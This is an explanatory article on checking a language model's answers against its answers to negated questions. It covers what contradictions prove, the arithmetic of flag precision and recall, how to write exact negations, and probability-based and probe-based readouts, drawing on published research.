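# Checking a language model's answer against its answer to the negated question

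## What a negation check is and what a failed check proves

If you ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether an albatross is an organism, and then separately ask whether an albatross is not an organism, it should answer yes to one question and no to the other. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, answered "true" to both.

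To run a negation check, a user asks a model about a claim and its negation in separate calls, then compares the two answers. The negation is the statement that is true exactly when the claim is false. The user can see whether the answers contradict each other without knowing anything about the subject. But a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the original answer is wrong, which is usually what the user wants to know.

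The check comes in two forms. In the yes/no form, a model passes if it says yes to exactly one of the two questions. It can fail by accepting both, as Llama 2 did with the albatross, or by rejecting both. In the probability form, the model gives one probability that the claim is true and another that the negation is true, and the two should sum to one. The sum gap is the difference between their actual sum and one. For instance, probabilities of 80% and 50% give a sum gap of 0.30. When a pair fails, the person running the check flags the original answer.

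Llama 2 70B failed most negation checks when Calanzone and colleagues tested it on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts about everyday things. It gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation in only 13% of pairs. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 20% when the model had to answer "true" or "false" and 5% when it had to answer "yes" or "no".

### An error signal without an answer key

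People usually measure how often a model is wrong by giving it questions with known answers and counting its mistakes. But many questions have no answer key. Nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known, and people disagree about the right decision in a legal case. When a program outperforms every human expert, there may be nobody competent to grade its individual decisions.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test models when nobody knows the correct answers. The method is to find questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives less, at least one of its forecasts is bad, and we can tell before the tournament starts.

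Researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. With no pawns on the board and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, and in 0.6% of them the engine's evaluation moved by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), when they rotated or mirrored the board. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect and then granted it after the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse. Recognizing these mistakes doesn't require expertise in chess or law.

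The idea of using contradictions to detect errors is older than language models. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, worked with programs that sort noun phrases into categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so a system that puts one phrase in both categories has made at least one error. The researchers used such violations, and how often different classifiers agreed, to estimate the classifiers' accuracy to within a few percent of the true value without labelled examples. But they had several classifiers for each category and many logical constraints between categories, whereas a negation check has one model and one constraint and so gives much less information for estimating accuracy.

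A negation check is easy to run on nearly any yes/no question, at the moment when somebody needs the answer. But passing it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, includes the claim that users can directly verify the correctness of logically consistent models without complicated benchmarks. That is false for negation consistency, and a four-row table is enough to show why.

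### What one pair of answers proves

Suppose the claim is definitely true or definitely false, the second question asks about its exact negation (which is harder to write than it sounds), and the model answers each question with a plain yes or no. The correct answers are then one yes and one no, and there are four possible pairs of answers the model can give.

| Original answer | Answer to the negated question | What the answers look like | Check |
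|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | one yes, one no | passes |
| wrong | right | the same answer twice | fails |
| right | wrong | the same answer twice | fails |
| wrong | wrong | one yes, one no | passes |

When a pair fails the yes/no negation check, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If both were wrong, they would be consistent with each other and the pair would pass. For consistency checks in general, Fluri and colleagues guarantee only that at least one answer is wrong.

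A failed check doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. In the albatross example, we already know that an albatross is an organism, so we can tell that Llama 2 got the original question right and the negated question wrong. Flagging the original answer would have been a false alarm.

The way a pair fails gives a little more information about the original answer. If the model accepts both the claim and its negation, its original yes is wrong exactly when the claim is false, so the share of wrong original answers in this group equals the share of false claims. If the model rejects both, its original no is wrong exactly when the claim is true, so the share of wrong original answers equals the share of true claims. The mix of true and false claims people ask about therefore affects how often a flagged answer is wrong, independently of the model.

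When a model passes a negation check, its two answers are either both right or both wrong. A model that has learned a falsehood and applies it consistently will reject the true statement, accept its negation and pass. Fluri and colleagues note more generally that finding no violations does not prove there are no errors.

Experiments by Calanzone and colleagues show both mistakes of interpretation in an extreme form. They gave a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, further training on different logical rules and measured its factual accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the model accepts more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones. When it had to answer the test questions "yes" or "no", a version trained only on the negation rule passed the check on every pair but had an F1 of 0.44. Under the same conditions, a version trained only on implications (if an albatross is a bird, then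 it is an animal) passed the check on none of the pairs but scored 0.99. Flagging failed pairs would have caught none of the first model's many mistakes and would have flagged every answer from the second, though nearly all of them were correct. These models are deliberately lopsided and nobody would deploy either, but they show that the result of the check isn't enough to establish whether an answer is correct.

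The number of failed pairs in a batch gives a minimum number of wrong answers. Each failed pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if twenty of a hundred pairs fail, at least twenty of the two hundred answers are wrong. Calculating this minimum requires no answer key. Llama 2 70B failed 87% of pairs on BeliefBank, so if every failure was a clean double yes or double no, at least 43% of its answers across the two forms of question were wrong. *Co-Validation*, by Madani, Pennock and Flake, similarly uses disagreement between two independently trained classifiers on unlabelled data to estimate their error. The minimum applies to both sets of answers together, though, and the errors could all be in the answers to the negated questions, which were asked only for the check.

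### How many flagged answers are wrong

A failed check shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but working out which one is probably wrong takes some arithmetic. Let e0 be the base error rate, the share of all original answers that are wrong. Let e1 be the share of answers to the negated questions that are wrong, f the share of pairs that fail the check, and b the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong.

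The pairs with only the original answer wrong make up e0 − b of the total, and those with only the negated question wrong make up e1 − b. These are the two failing rows of the table, so

f = (e0 − b) + (e1 − b) = e0 + e1 − 2b.

In an earlier paper also titled *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive this identity for two classifiers labelling the same data, writing it in terms of agreement, 1 − f. Here the two classifiers are one model asked a question and its negation.

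Solving for b gives b = (e0 + e1 − f) / 2. The share of pairs in which the flag lands on a wrong original answer is e0 − b, which comes to (f + e0 − e1) / 2. Dividing that by the share of pairs flagged gives flag precision, the share of flagged original answers that are wrong:

precision = (f + e0 − e1) / (2f).

Dividing it by the base error rate instead gives flag recall, the share of wrong original answers that the check flags:

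recall = (f + e0 − e1) / (2 × e0).

The precision formula equals one half when e0 and e1 are equal, and it rises above one half only when e0 is larger. So a flagged answer is more likely wrong than right only if the model answers the negated questions more accurately than the original ones. That would be unusual, because negation tends to make questions harder. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases after the question was negated, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Most flags will therefore usually fall on correct answers, and reversing the model's answer whenever the check fails will lower accuracy.

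A flag can still carry information with a precision well under one half. It only has to pick out answers that are wrong more often than the average answer, meaning that precision has to exceed e0. Rearranging the formula, this happens when

f × (1 − 2 × e0) > e1 − e0

When the base error rate is below one half, a model must be more likely to get the negated question right if it missed the original than to get the negated question wrong if it got the original right.

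Suppose a model gets 15% of original questions and 25% of negated ones wrong, and 20% of the pairs fail the check. Out of 1,000 pairs, 200 fail. The original answer is wrong in 50 of those, and the negated answer is wrong in the other 150. Among the 800 pairs that pass, both answers are wrong in 100. A flagged original answer is therefore twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one (25% against 12.5%), but three in four flagged answers are still correct. The check flags 50 of the 150 wrong original answers, or a third.

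The result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate of 20%. If the two kinds of error were independent, missing the original question would make the model no more likely to miss the negated one. Then b would be 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 and f would be 0.325, which would raise precision to about 35% and recall to 75%. The table below keeps the two error rates fixed and varies only how much the errors overlap. Its first and last rows are the limits of what is arithmetically possible.

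| Pairs that fail | Pairs wrong twice | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 32.5% (independent errors) | 3.75% | 34.6% | 5.6% | 75% |
| 40% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% | 100% |

In the top row, the model repeats all of its original errors on the negated question and adds some new ones caused by the negation. Every flag is therefore a false alarm, and a flagged answer is safer than an unflagged one. The break-even point for this model is a failure rate of about 14.3%. Above that rate, a flagged original answer is more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, while below it the flagged answer is slightly more likely to be right. With the error rates held fixed, fewer contradictions mean more pairs in which both answers are wrong, so a contradiction is weaker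 evidence of an error in the original answer.

If the model's errors on a question and its negation are independent, a flag carries information whenever the model does better than a coin toss on the negated questions, and recall is 1 − e1. This assumption favors the check, and there is little reason to expect it to hold. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell remark that competing classifiers do not make independent errors in most practical applications, and their classifiers at least looked at different features of the data. A negation check asks one model about the same fact twice. If the model has the fact wrong, the same misinformation can affect both answers, so they are likely to be consistent and wrong. The check should do better at catching answers the model was unsure of, because small changes in the question can change those answers.

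If the model does no better on the negated questions than on the original ones, precision cannot exceed e0 / (e0 + e1), which it reaches when the model never gets both questions in a pair wrong. This ceiling falls when a model improves faster on the original questions than on the negated ones. With error rates of 2% on the original questions and 10% on the negated ones, at least five in six flags are false alarms. A flagged answer might still be eight times as likely to be wrong as the average answer, so the flag's usefulness depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

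All of this needs e0 and e1, but without an answer key, the check gives only f. Since f depends on three unknowns (the two error rates and their overlap), it can't determine either error rate or even distinguish a good model from a terrible one. A model that is wrong on 15% of original questions and 25% of negated ones can fail exactly as many checks as a model that is wrong on 85% and 75%, because making every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right leaves each pair's result unchanged. Platanios, Poon and colleagues describe the same symmetry in their own setting, and where the logical constraints do not break it, they assume that most classifiers beat chance. That assumption is reasonable for a current language model on everyday facts, but less so on questions that somebody chose because models get them wrong.

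Platanios, Blum and Mitchell show that if three classifiers make independent errors, their three pairwise agreement rates are enough to solve exactly for their three error rates. A third wording of the question could serve as the third classifier, but a single model's errors on the three wordings are unlikely to be independent. In practice, somebody has to mark a sample of flagged and unflagged answers by hand to learn how well a flag predicts a wrong answer for a given model and kind of question. They can then flag new questions of the same kind without an answer key.

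### What a sum gap proves

A probability usually can't be counted as simply right or wrong, but a corresponding guarantee still holds. Let p be the probability the model gives to the claim and q the probability it gives to the negation. The sum gap g is the absolute value of p + q − 1. Fluri and colleagues use the same quantity for forecasts, where the second question asks about the event not happening.

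Now take any coherent pair of probabilities, r for the claim and 1 − r for its negation. The number r could be the judgement of a perfect forecaster, or it could be 1 or 0 according to whether the claim is true. Since

p + q − 1 = (p − r) + (q − (1 − r)),

the triangle inequality (the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes) gives

g ≤ |p − r| + |q − (1 − r)|.

A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. If their sum differs from 100% by g, the errors in the two answers must total at least g, so at least one answer is off by g/2 or more. For the model that said 80% and 50%, the sum is 30 percentage points too high, so at least one answer is off by 15 points or more, whatever the correct probabilities are.

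As before, the guarantee applies to the two answers together. If the right probability for the claim is 80%, the original answer is correct and the whole gap comes from the answer to the negated question. If it is 50%, the original answer is 30 points too high. The bound can't be tightened, because the two errors add up to exactly 30 points whenever the right probability is between 50% and 80%.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that, under any proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better however things turn out. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that forecasters minimise, on average, by announcing the probability they really hold. The best-known example is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

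Taking half the gap off each number in the 80% and 50% pair gives 65% and 35%. If the claim is true, the Brier score over the two answers falls from 0.145 to 0.1225, and if it is false, from 0.445 to 0.4225. The improvement is g²/4 in both cases, where g is the gap. Although this correction always improves the pair's score, it may well make the answer the user asked for worse. Here that answer moves from 80% to 65%, which is less accurate if the claim is true.

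The two forms of the check can also disagree. Probabilities of 51% and 52% have a sum gap of 0.03, but a model that answers yes to anything above 50% would answer yes to both statements and fail the yes/no check. Probabilities of 95% and 45% have a sum gap of 0.40 but pass the yes/no check. The first model seems to favor neither statement, while the second seems to favor one fairly strongly, so neither form of the check can replace the other.

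A model that answers 50% to every question has a sum gap of zero on every pair, but its answers give the user no information. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes this problem in a method that uses the sum-to-one property as a training signal. The method searches a language model's internal activity for a direction that behaves like truth, in the sense that the probabilities read from it for a "yes" answer and a "no" answer add up to one. Assigning 0.5 to everything would satisfy that requirement perfectly, so the training objective includes a second term that rewards confidence. A negation check has no such term, so ranking models by sum gap alone places one that always answers 50% above every model that gives confident answers but is occasionally inconsistent.

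## Writing a question that truly negates the claim

A failed check proves that the model made an error only if the second question asks about the exact negation of the claim. Suppose the claim is "Kenya will win Saturday's football match against Ghana". The match could end in a draw, so "Kenya will lose" is not the exact negation, though most people would accept it as the opposite. If the match is drawn, "no" is the right answer to both questions, and a model that answers "no" twice fails the check without having made a mistake.

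### Five ways to ask

| Method | Negated question | Is it exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | Is it true that Kenya will not win? | Yes, if "not" covers the whole claim |
| Ask about falsity | Is it false that Kenya will win? | Yes |
| Use an antonym | Will Kenya lose? | No, it leaves out a draw |
| Name the other possibilities | Will Ghana win, or will the match end in a draw? | Only if the list is complete (a storm could stop the match) |
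| Write a complement with its own resolution rule | Will Kenya fail to win? Yes for a defeat, a draw or no result | Yes, if the two rules cover every case between them |

Inserting "not" is the easiest method to automate, and it leaves the rest of the question unchanged. But the writer has to put the word in the right place, and models often misinterpret it.

Starting a question with "Is it false that" negates the whole claim, so the writer doesn't have to decide where to put "not". Models still answer this form less accurately than the plain question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from statements such as "Savir must be at the party". The models were right 71.0% of the time when the question began "Is it true that" and 58.4% when it began "Is it false that", the smallest drop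 among the five styles of question compared. Step-by-step reasoning was turned off wherever a model allowed it, so models that reason before answering may lose less accuracy.

Antonyms sound more natural than explicit negations, but only a few negate a claim exactly. Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, a system for detecting false statements, prefer freely worded opposites because explicit negations can sound mechanical and offer little to argue about. They pair "Chairs with cotton seats are durable" with "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast", but a chair of average durability fits neither description. "Odd" and "even" are exact opposites for whole numbers.

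Naming the other possibilities avoids the word "not", but it doesn't reliably make models more consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) took texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. They asked whether a label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. Every question included a reminder that exactly one label was correct, so the last two questions were equivalent. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave those two questions probabilities that differed by 0.060 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the difference was 0.106, measured from the probability that its reply began with "yes". Qwen's average sum gap was larger with the list of alternatives (0.343) than with "not" (0.293), while Jev's was slightly smaller (0.054 against 0.064). Comparisons of sum gaps across models or topics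 therefore need to use the same form of negation throughout.

A forecasting question usually has a resolution rule that settles what counts as yes, so negating the question's wording is not enough. The complement's rule must give yes in exactly the cases where the original rule gives no. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" whose rule accepts landings up to December 31, 2030. If someone wrote the complement from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. Another sample question in the paper, about a Russian Moon landing, resolves to no if the public information is unclear. Its complement must resolve to yes in that case, because copying the default would let both answers be no.

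### Pairs that only look like opposites

"Kenya will win" and "Kenya will lose" are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false. A claim and its negation are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. *Cathoristic logic* (2014), a paper on reasoning with incompatible statements, quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom's description of a claim's negation as its minimal contrary, the one that all its other contraries entail. For example, "Kenya will lose" and "The match will end in a draw" each entail "Kenya will not win", but "Kenya will not win" entails neither of them.

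The same mistake is common with "all" and "none". The negation of "All the jurors voted to convict" is "At least one juror did not vote to convict". If someone writes "None of the jurors voted to convict" instead, and eight of the twelve did, both the original claim and the supposed negation are false.

Contraries can still reveal an error if a model accepts both, but a model that rejects both may be right. Similarly, the probabilities of two contraries should not add up to more than one, but they can add up to less. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the Democrats and the Republicans each at 60% to win the same presidential election. Those forecasts are incoherent, but 45% each would be coherent because someone else could win. "Some jurors voted to convict" and "Some jurors did not" can both be true but cannot both be false, so only rejecting both proves an error.

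Scope errors happen when the negation covers the wrong part of the sentence. Inserting "not" into the claim about the jurors gives "All the jurors did not vote to convict", which could mean that none did or only that some did not. A misplaced "not" can also turn "The board fired the manager who lied" into "The board fired the manager who did not lie", a statement about a different manager. And some sentences contain a negative word without denying their main statement, as in "Not long ago, the company made a profit". A program that only searches for negative words would accept such a sentence as a negation. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test suite focused on this pattern, which linguists call sub-clausal negation, and the language models of the time did worse on it than on existing negation tests.

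Other pairs share an assumption that may be false. "Marta has stopped smoking" and "Marta has not stopped smoking" both suggest that Marta used to smoke. If she never did, a careful person might reject both. Putting the negation outside the sentence helps. *Cathoristic logic* points out that "It is not the case that Pierre is the King of France" would be true if Jacques were king, and also if France had no king. A question that begins "Is it false that" works the same way, although a model may still object to the assumption instead of answering.

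Vague words cause trouble in borderline cases. Gupta and colleagues tested the claim "PVC paddleboards are lightweight". For a board of medium weight, neither "lightweight" nor "not lightweight" seems clearly right, so rejecting both isn't obviously a mistake. It is also unclear whether the claim is about all such boards or most of them. Three people labelled each claim, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed that it was true or that it was false. That removes the worst cases, but it is better to rewrite the claim with a number, such as "Most PVC paddleboards on sale in 2025 weigh less than 10 kilograms".

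Double negatives can be logically correct but hard to read. Li and colleagues renamed the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe" in one of their datasets as "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking "is the label not no?" They also repeated their analysis without the two labels that denote falsity, "negative" and "contradiction". Qwen's average sum gap rose from 0.293 to 0.385, so double negatives were not the main source of its inconsistency. The simplest way to negate a claim that already contains "not" is to remove the word.

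English speakers also use negative questions to ask for agreement. Someone who asks "Isn't Kenya going to win?" expects a yes, meaning that Kenya will win. A model that predicts a Kenyan victory may therefore answer yes to both this question and the original. The check would then mark the two answers as inconsistent even though they agree.

Hasan and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of wording by comparing "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", and "invalid" with "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the prefixed questions and 84.5% of the "not" questions, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. The model may have taken the "not" questions as requests for agreement, or it may have overlooked the "not", since both would produce the same answers. Neither explanation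 is complete, because "Is it not probable that…?" sounds just as leading and the models got 56.5% of those questions right. Li and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?", which is safer whatever the cause.

### How researchers make and vet pairs

Yoon and colleagues used fixed grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions, with a parser to find the right verb. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then judged the 126,756 resulting pairs and rejected 17.13%, mostly for scope errors. "Never" accounted for 84% of the scope errors because it adds a claim about time, as in "What is never the capital of India?". These were "what" and "who" questions, so the rejection rate may not apply to yes/no questions, but "never" would distort those too.

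That rate also depends on who is judging. Three of the researchers marked 240 pairs by hand, and all three agreed about scope in only 77% of them. The model matched their majority verdict in 85%.

Language models can both write the negations and check them. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, made a dataset called NegHalu to test whether models can spot false statements that contain a negation. They told GPT-4o to add "not" exactly once, so that a true statement became false or a false one true. Three more runs of GPT-4o, each with a different level of randomness, then judged the logic of the negation and the new true/false label. The researchers kept an example only if all three runs approved both. The dataset fell from 6,257 examples to 1,950, partly because they also balanced the numbers of true and false statements. In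 the two subsets they did not balance, 112 of 400 examples (28%) were removed.

The researchers then read all 1,950 sentences that the three judges had unanimously approved. They corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong and reworded two double negatives, changing about 1.5% of the total. The judges may have missed these problems because all three were the same model that wrote the sentences, and so were likely to miss the same errors it did.

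Gupta and colleagues ask a language model to negate a claim in two ways, as a freely worded opposite and as an explicit negation. A smaller model, trained to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (language inference), then checks the free version against the claim. If it finds no contradiction, the system uses the explicit negation, which happened in 19–28% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers graded a sample of 300 by hand and found that 78.0% of the free versions were correct. The rate was 84.5% for claims about qualities but only 63.2% for precise numbers. After the check and the fallback, 95.6% of the final versions were correct.

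This method tests whether the two statements can both be true, but not whether they can both be false, so it accepts contraries. The researchers' example about durable chairs suggests that they counted contraries as correct, in which case fewer than 95.6% were exact negations. That does little harm in their system, where two matching answers start a debate between copies of the model. For a negation check, the inference model would also have to confirm that the explicit negation implies the free version. "Kenya will not win" doesn't imply "Kenya will lose", so the check would reject that pair.

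Paleka and colleagues use a separate language model call to reject any pair of questions whose resolution rules are not truly opposed. They don't report how many pairs this check rejected. An earlier filter, which looked for unclear questions and rules that didn't match their titles, passed 242 of more than 500 questions from forecasting sites. That filter judged single questions, so its pass rate doesn't show how often negations go wrong.

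Simpler filters let through many sentences that don't contradict the original. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki (2024), in *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, keep a generated sentence if it closely resembles the original and contains a negative word or prefix. One of their published examples turns "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests" into "They didn't care for cooking dinner and serving it to their guests". People can cook and serve dinner without liking it, so both sentences can be true. The method was meant to produce varied training data, and the researchers warn that a negation may preserve or reverse the original label.

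Relying on a language model to recognize a negation is also risky, because this is one of the skills a negation check depends on. *Not What You Meant* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT models were only modestly good at telling whether one sentence negates another. Current models may do better, but a person should still read some of the pairs.

### How invalid pairs inflate the number of flags

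A few invalid pairs hardly matter if the model fails the check often. They matter a great deal if it rarely does. Suppose 4% of 1,000 pairs are invalid, close to the error rate that Gupta and colleagues had left after vetting. Suppose also that half of these 40 pairs fail even though the model answers both questions correctly. (The half is a guess. For "win" and "lose", it would be the share of matches that end in a draw.)

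| Valid pairs that fail | Flags from valid pairs | Flags from invalid pairs | Share of flags due to invalid pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 192 | 20 | 9% |
| 5% | 48 | 20 | 29% |
| 2% | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 68% |

When 2% of valid pairs fail, the 20 invalid pairs roughly double the number of flags. These extra flags are all false alarms, because the original answers were right. If a quarter of the flags on valid pairs mark a wrong original answer, flag precision falls from 25% to about 12%. The guaranteed minimum number of wrong answers also falls, from 39 to 19, because 20 of the 39 failed pairs are invalid. With a better model, invalid pairs cause a larger share of the flags, because the model fails fewer valid pairs while the number of invalid pairs stays the same.

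### Vetting a batch of pairs

1. Tidy the claims before negating them. Add dates and thresholds, remove existing negations where possible, and drop claims that rest on a doubtful assumption.
2. Use one form of negation throughout, either "Is it true that … not …?" or "Is it false that …?". For forecasts, write out both resolution rules and check what each gives if the event is cancelled or the evidence is unclear.
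3. For each pair, ask a person, or a model other than the one under test, to describe a situation in which both statements are true and another in which both are false. Rewrite or discard the pair if either situation is possible.
4. Have a person read a random sample of the remaining pairs. If 100 pairs contain no invalid ones, the invalid share of the batch is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean pairs.
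5. After running the check, reread every pair that failed, without looking at the model's answers. Remove the flags from invalid pairs and report how many there were.

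## Getting the two answers and measuring the mismatch

Once a pair of questions is valid, the person running the check has to choose how to ask them and how to make the replies comparable. These choices can reverse the result. Li and colleagues put the same 480 pairs to Qwen3.8-27B and read its answers in two ways. When the model failed the check, it nearly always rejected both statements under one method and usually accepted both under the other.

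### Asking the two questions

Asking the question and its negation in separate calls keeps the first answer out of the input for the second. In a single conversation, the model can produce a consistent pair just by reversing its first answer.

Sending questions together or separately made no difference for Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in one request, in shuffled order, its average sum gap was 0.064, the same as with separate requests. Bundling the questions changed its answers by 0.0116 on average, about as much as repeating a request did (0.0118). This may not hold for a chatbot, because a chatbot writes text that its later answers could copy.

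Everything except the negation should stay the same between the two calls, including the instructions and the answer format. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability that five open models gave to answers they had already produced, changing only the text before each answer. With only the question before it, a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the full prompt that had produced the answer, this happened 76% of the time. The study used short factual answers rather than yes or no, but the probability of "yes" also depends on the text before it.

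Reminding the model that exactly one of the two statements is true can make its answers more consistent, but it can also make them less so. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested such a reminder on three small open models playing agents in a simulation. Each agent gave the probability of a claim after seeing its own earlier estimate and those of other agents, and the researchers reversed these estimates when they asked about the opposite claim. The reminder made Gemma-3-4B more consistent, but it raised Qwen3-4B's sum gap by about 0.1 when that model had no evidence. Anyone who adds a reminder should therefore test it first and use it in both calls.

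### Turning a reply into a yes, a no or a probability

The simplest method is to ask for a yes or no. This works with any chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided. The word "yes" can also conflict with the sentence that follows it. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that the opening word and the sentence disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Isn't it…?", which is another reason to avoid such questions in a negation check.

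First-token probability keeps the information about confidence. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could begin its answer. Li and colleagues took the 100 most likely tokens, added up the probabilities of those that spelled "yes" in any capitalization, did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. Before rescaling, the totals had a median sum of 0.968. For questions that offered two alternatives ("Is it true that the label is either X or Y?"), the sum was below 0.8 in 29.8% of cases, so the rescaled number left out more than 0.2 of the probability in those cases.

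Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, so users have to ask the model to write out a probability. These verbalized probabilities tend to be coarse. In 960 answers, Qwen3.8-27B used only eight values, and 70.1% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Since those two values sum to one, the model can look perfectly consistent on most pairs and be far off on the rest.

Another option is to ask each question many times with random sampling and count the share of yes answers. If the model doesn't reason first, this estimates the first-token probability, but it takes more computation than reading it directly and the result is noisy. With 20 samples per question, a perfectly coherent model with a true yes probability of 50% would show an average sum gap of about 0.13 from sampling error alone.

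Reasoning before answering complicates first-token readings, because the reasoning often settles the answer and pushes the probability toward 0 or 1. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) measured the effect on predictions about shoppers, such as whether a customer would use a coupon. They read the probability of "yes" either immediately or after the model had written a few sentences of reasoning. The immediate reading ranked the outcomes better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 percentage points on the measure that Kim and Kang used. The difference was largest for models with extra training on shopping data, and one model without that training did slightly better with reasoning on one task. The result may therefore not apply to general-purpose models answering factual questions.

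It is less clear whether reasoning makes the two answers more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested seven frontier models on a different rule of probability, reports that persistent inconsistencies were unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning. But Li and colleagues, who turned reasoning off, cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed almost exactly to one. Paleka and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning. When reasoning was on, they let the model write freely and used a second call to extract the probability, because they worried that a strict output format would make the reasoning worse.

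### Reading the answer from the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't need its reply. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced a method called *contrast-consistent search*, in which researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both versions through the model and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes along the way. They subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the two versions don't differ merely because of their endings. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns a hidden state into a probability that the version is true.

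Training needs no answer key. If the probe gives u to the "Yes" version and v to the "No" version, it tries to minimize

(u + v − 1)² + min(u, v)².

The second term is the reward for confidence mentioned earlier. It adds a penalty of 0.25 for a probe that always answers 50% and no penalty for one that answers 100% to one version and 0% to the other. The first term is still needed, because the second adds no penalty for a probe that answers 0% to both versions.

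Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer. But a probe whose two outputs sum to one hasn't necessarily found the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe tracking any yes/no feature of the questions can get a perfect score on this objective. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that irrelevant sentences placed before a claim also changed the probes' outputs.

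Training on "Yes" and "No" versions of one sentence doesn't guarantee consistency on a separately worded negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal applied this method to newer models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) and noted that the scores for contradictory statements may not sum to one. A user who reads answers this way would still have to run the negation check.

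### Scoring the mismatch

The sum gap used so far, |p + q − 1|, is an absolute value, so it does not show the direction of the inconsistency. As before, p is the model's probability for the claim and q is its probability for the negation. The signed sum gap, p + q − 1, is positive when the model gives the two statements too much total probability and negative when it gives them too little.

Averaging signed gaps over many pairs can reveal an answer lean, but gaps in opposite directions cancel. Imel and Qi tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims that fact-checkers had rated as supported or refuted. On the refuted claims, its average signed gap was only 0.025, so the model would look consistent from that average alone, but its average absolute gap was 0.287. On the supported claims, the signed and absolute averages were 0.349 and 0.365, so nearly all the gaps were positive.

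The *same-side rate* is the share of pairs in which both probabilities are above 0.5 or both are below it. On these pairs, a system that uses 0.5 as the cutoff between yes and no would accept both or reject both.

All these scores treat a ten-point inconsistency the same way near 50% as near 99%. Paleka and colleagues object to this, comparing a model that gives a claim 50% and its negation 60% with one that gives them 89% and 1%. The absolute gap is 0.10 in both cases. But in the second case, the 1% for the negation implies 99% for the claim, or odds of 99 to 1, while the direct answer of 89% implies odds of about 8 to 1. In the first case, the two probabilities for the claim are 50% and 40%, which are much closer in odds.

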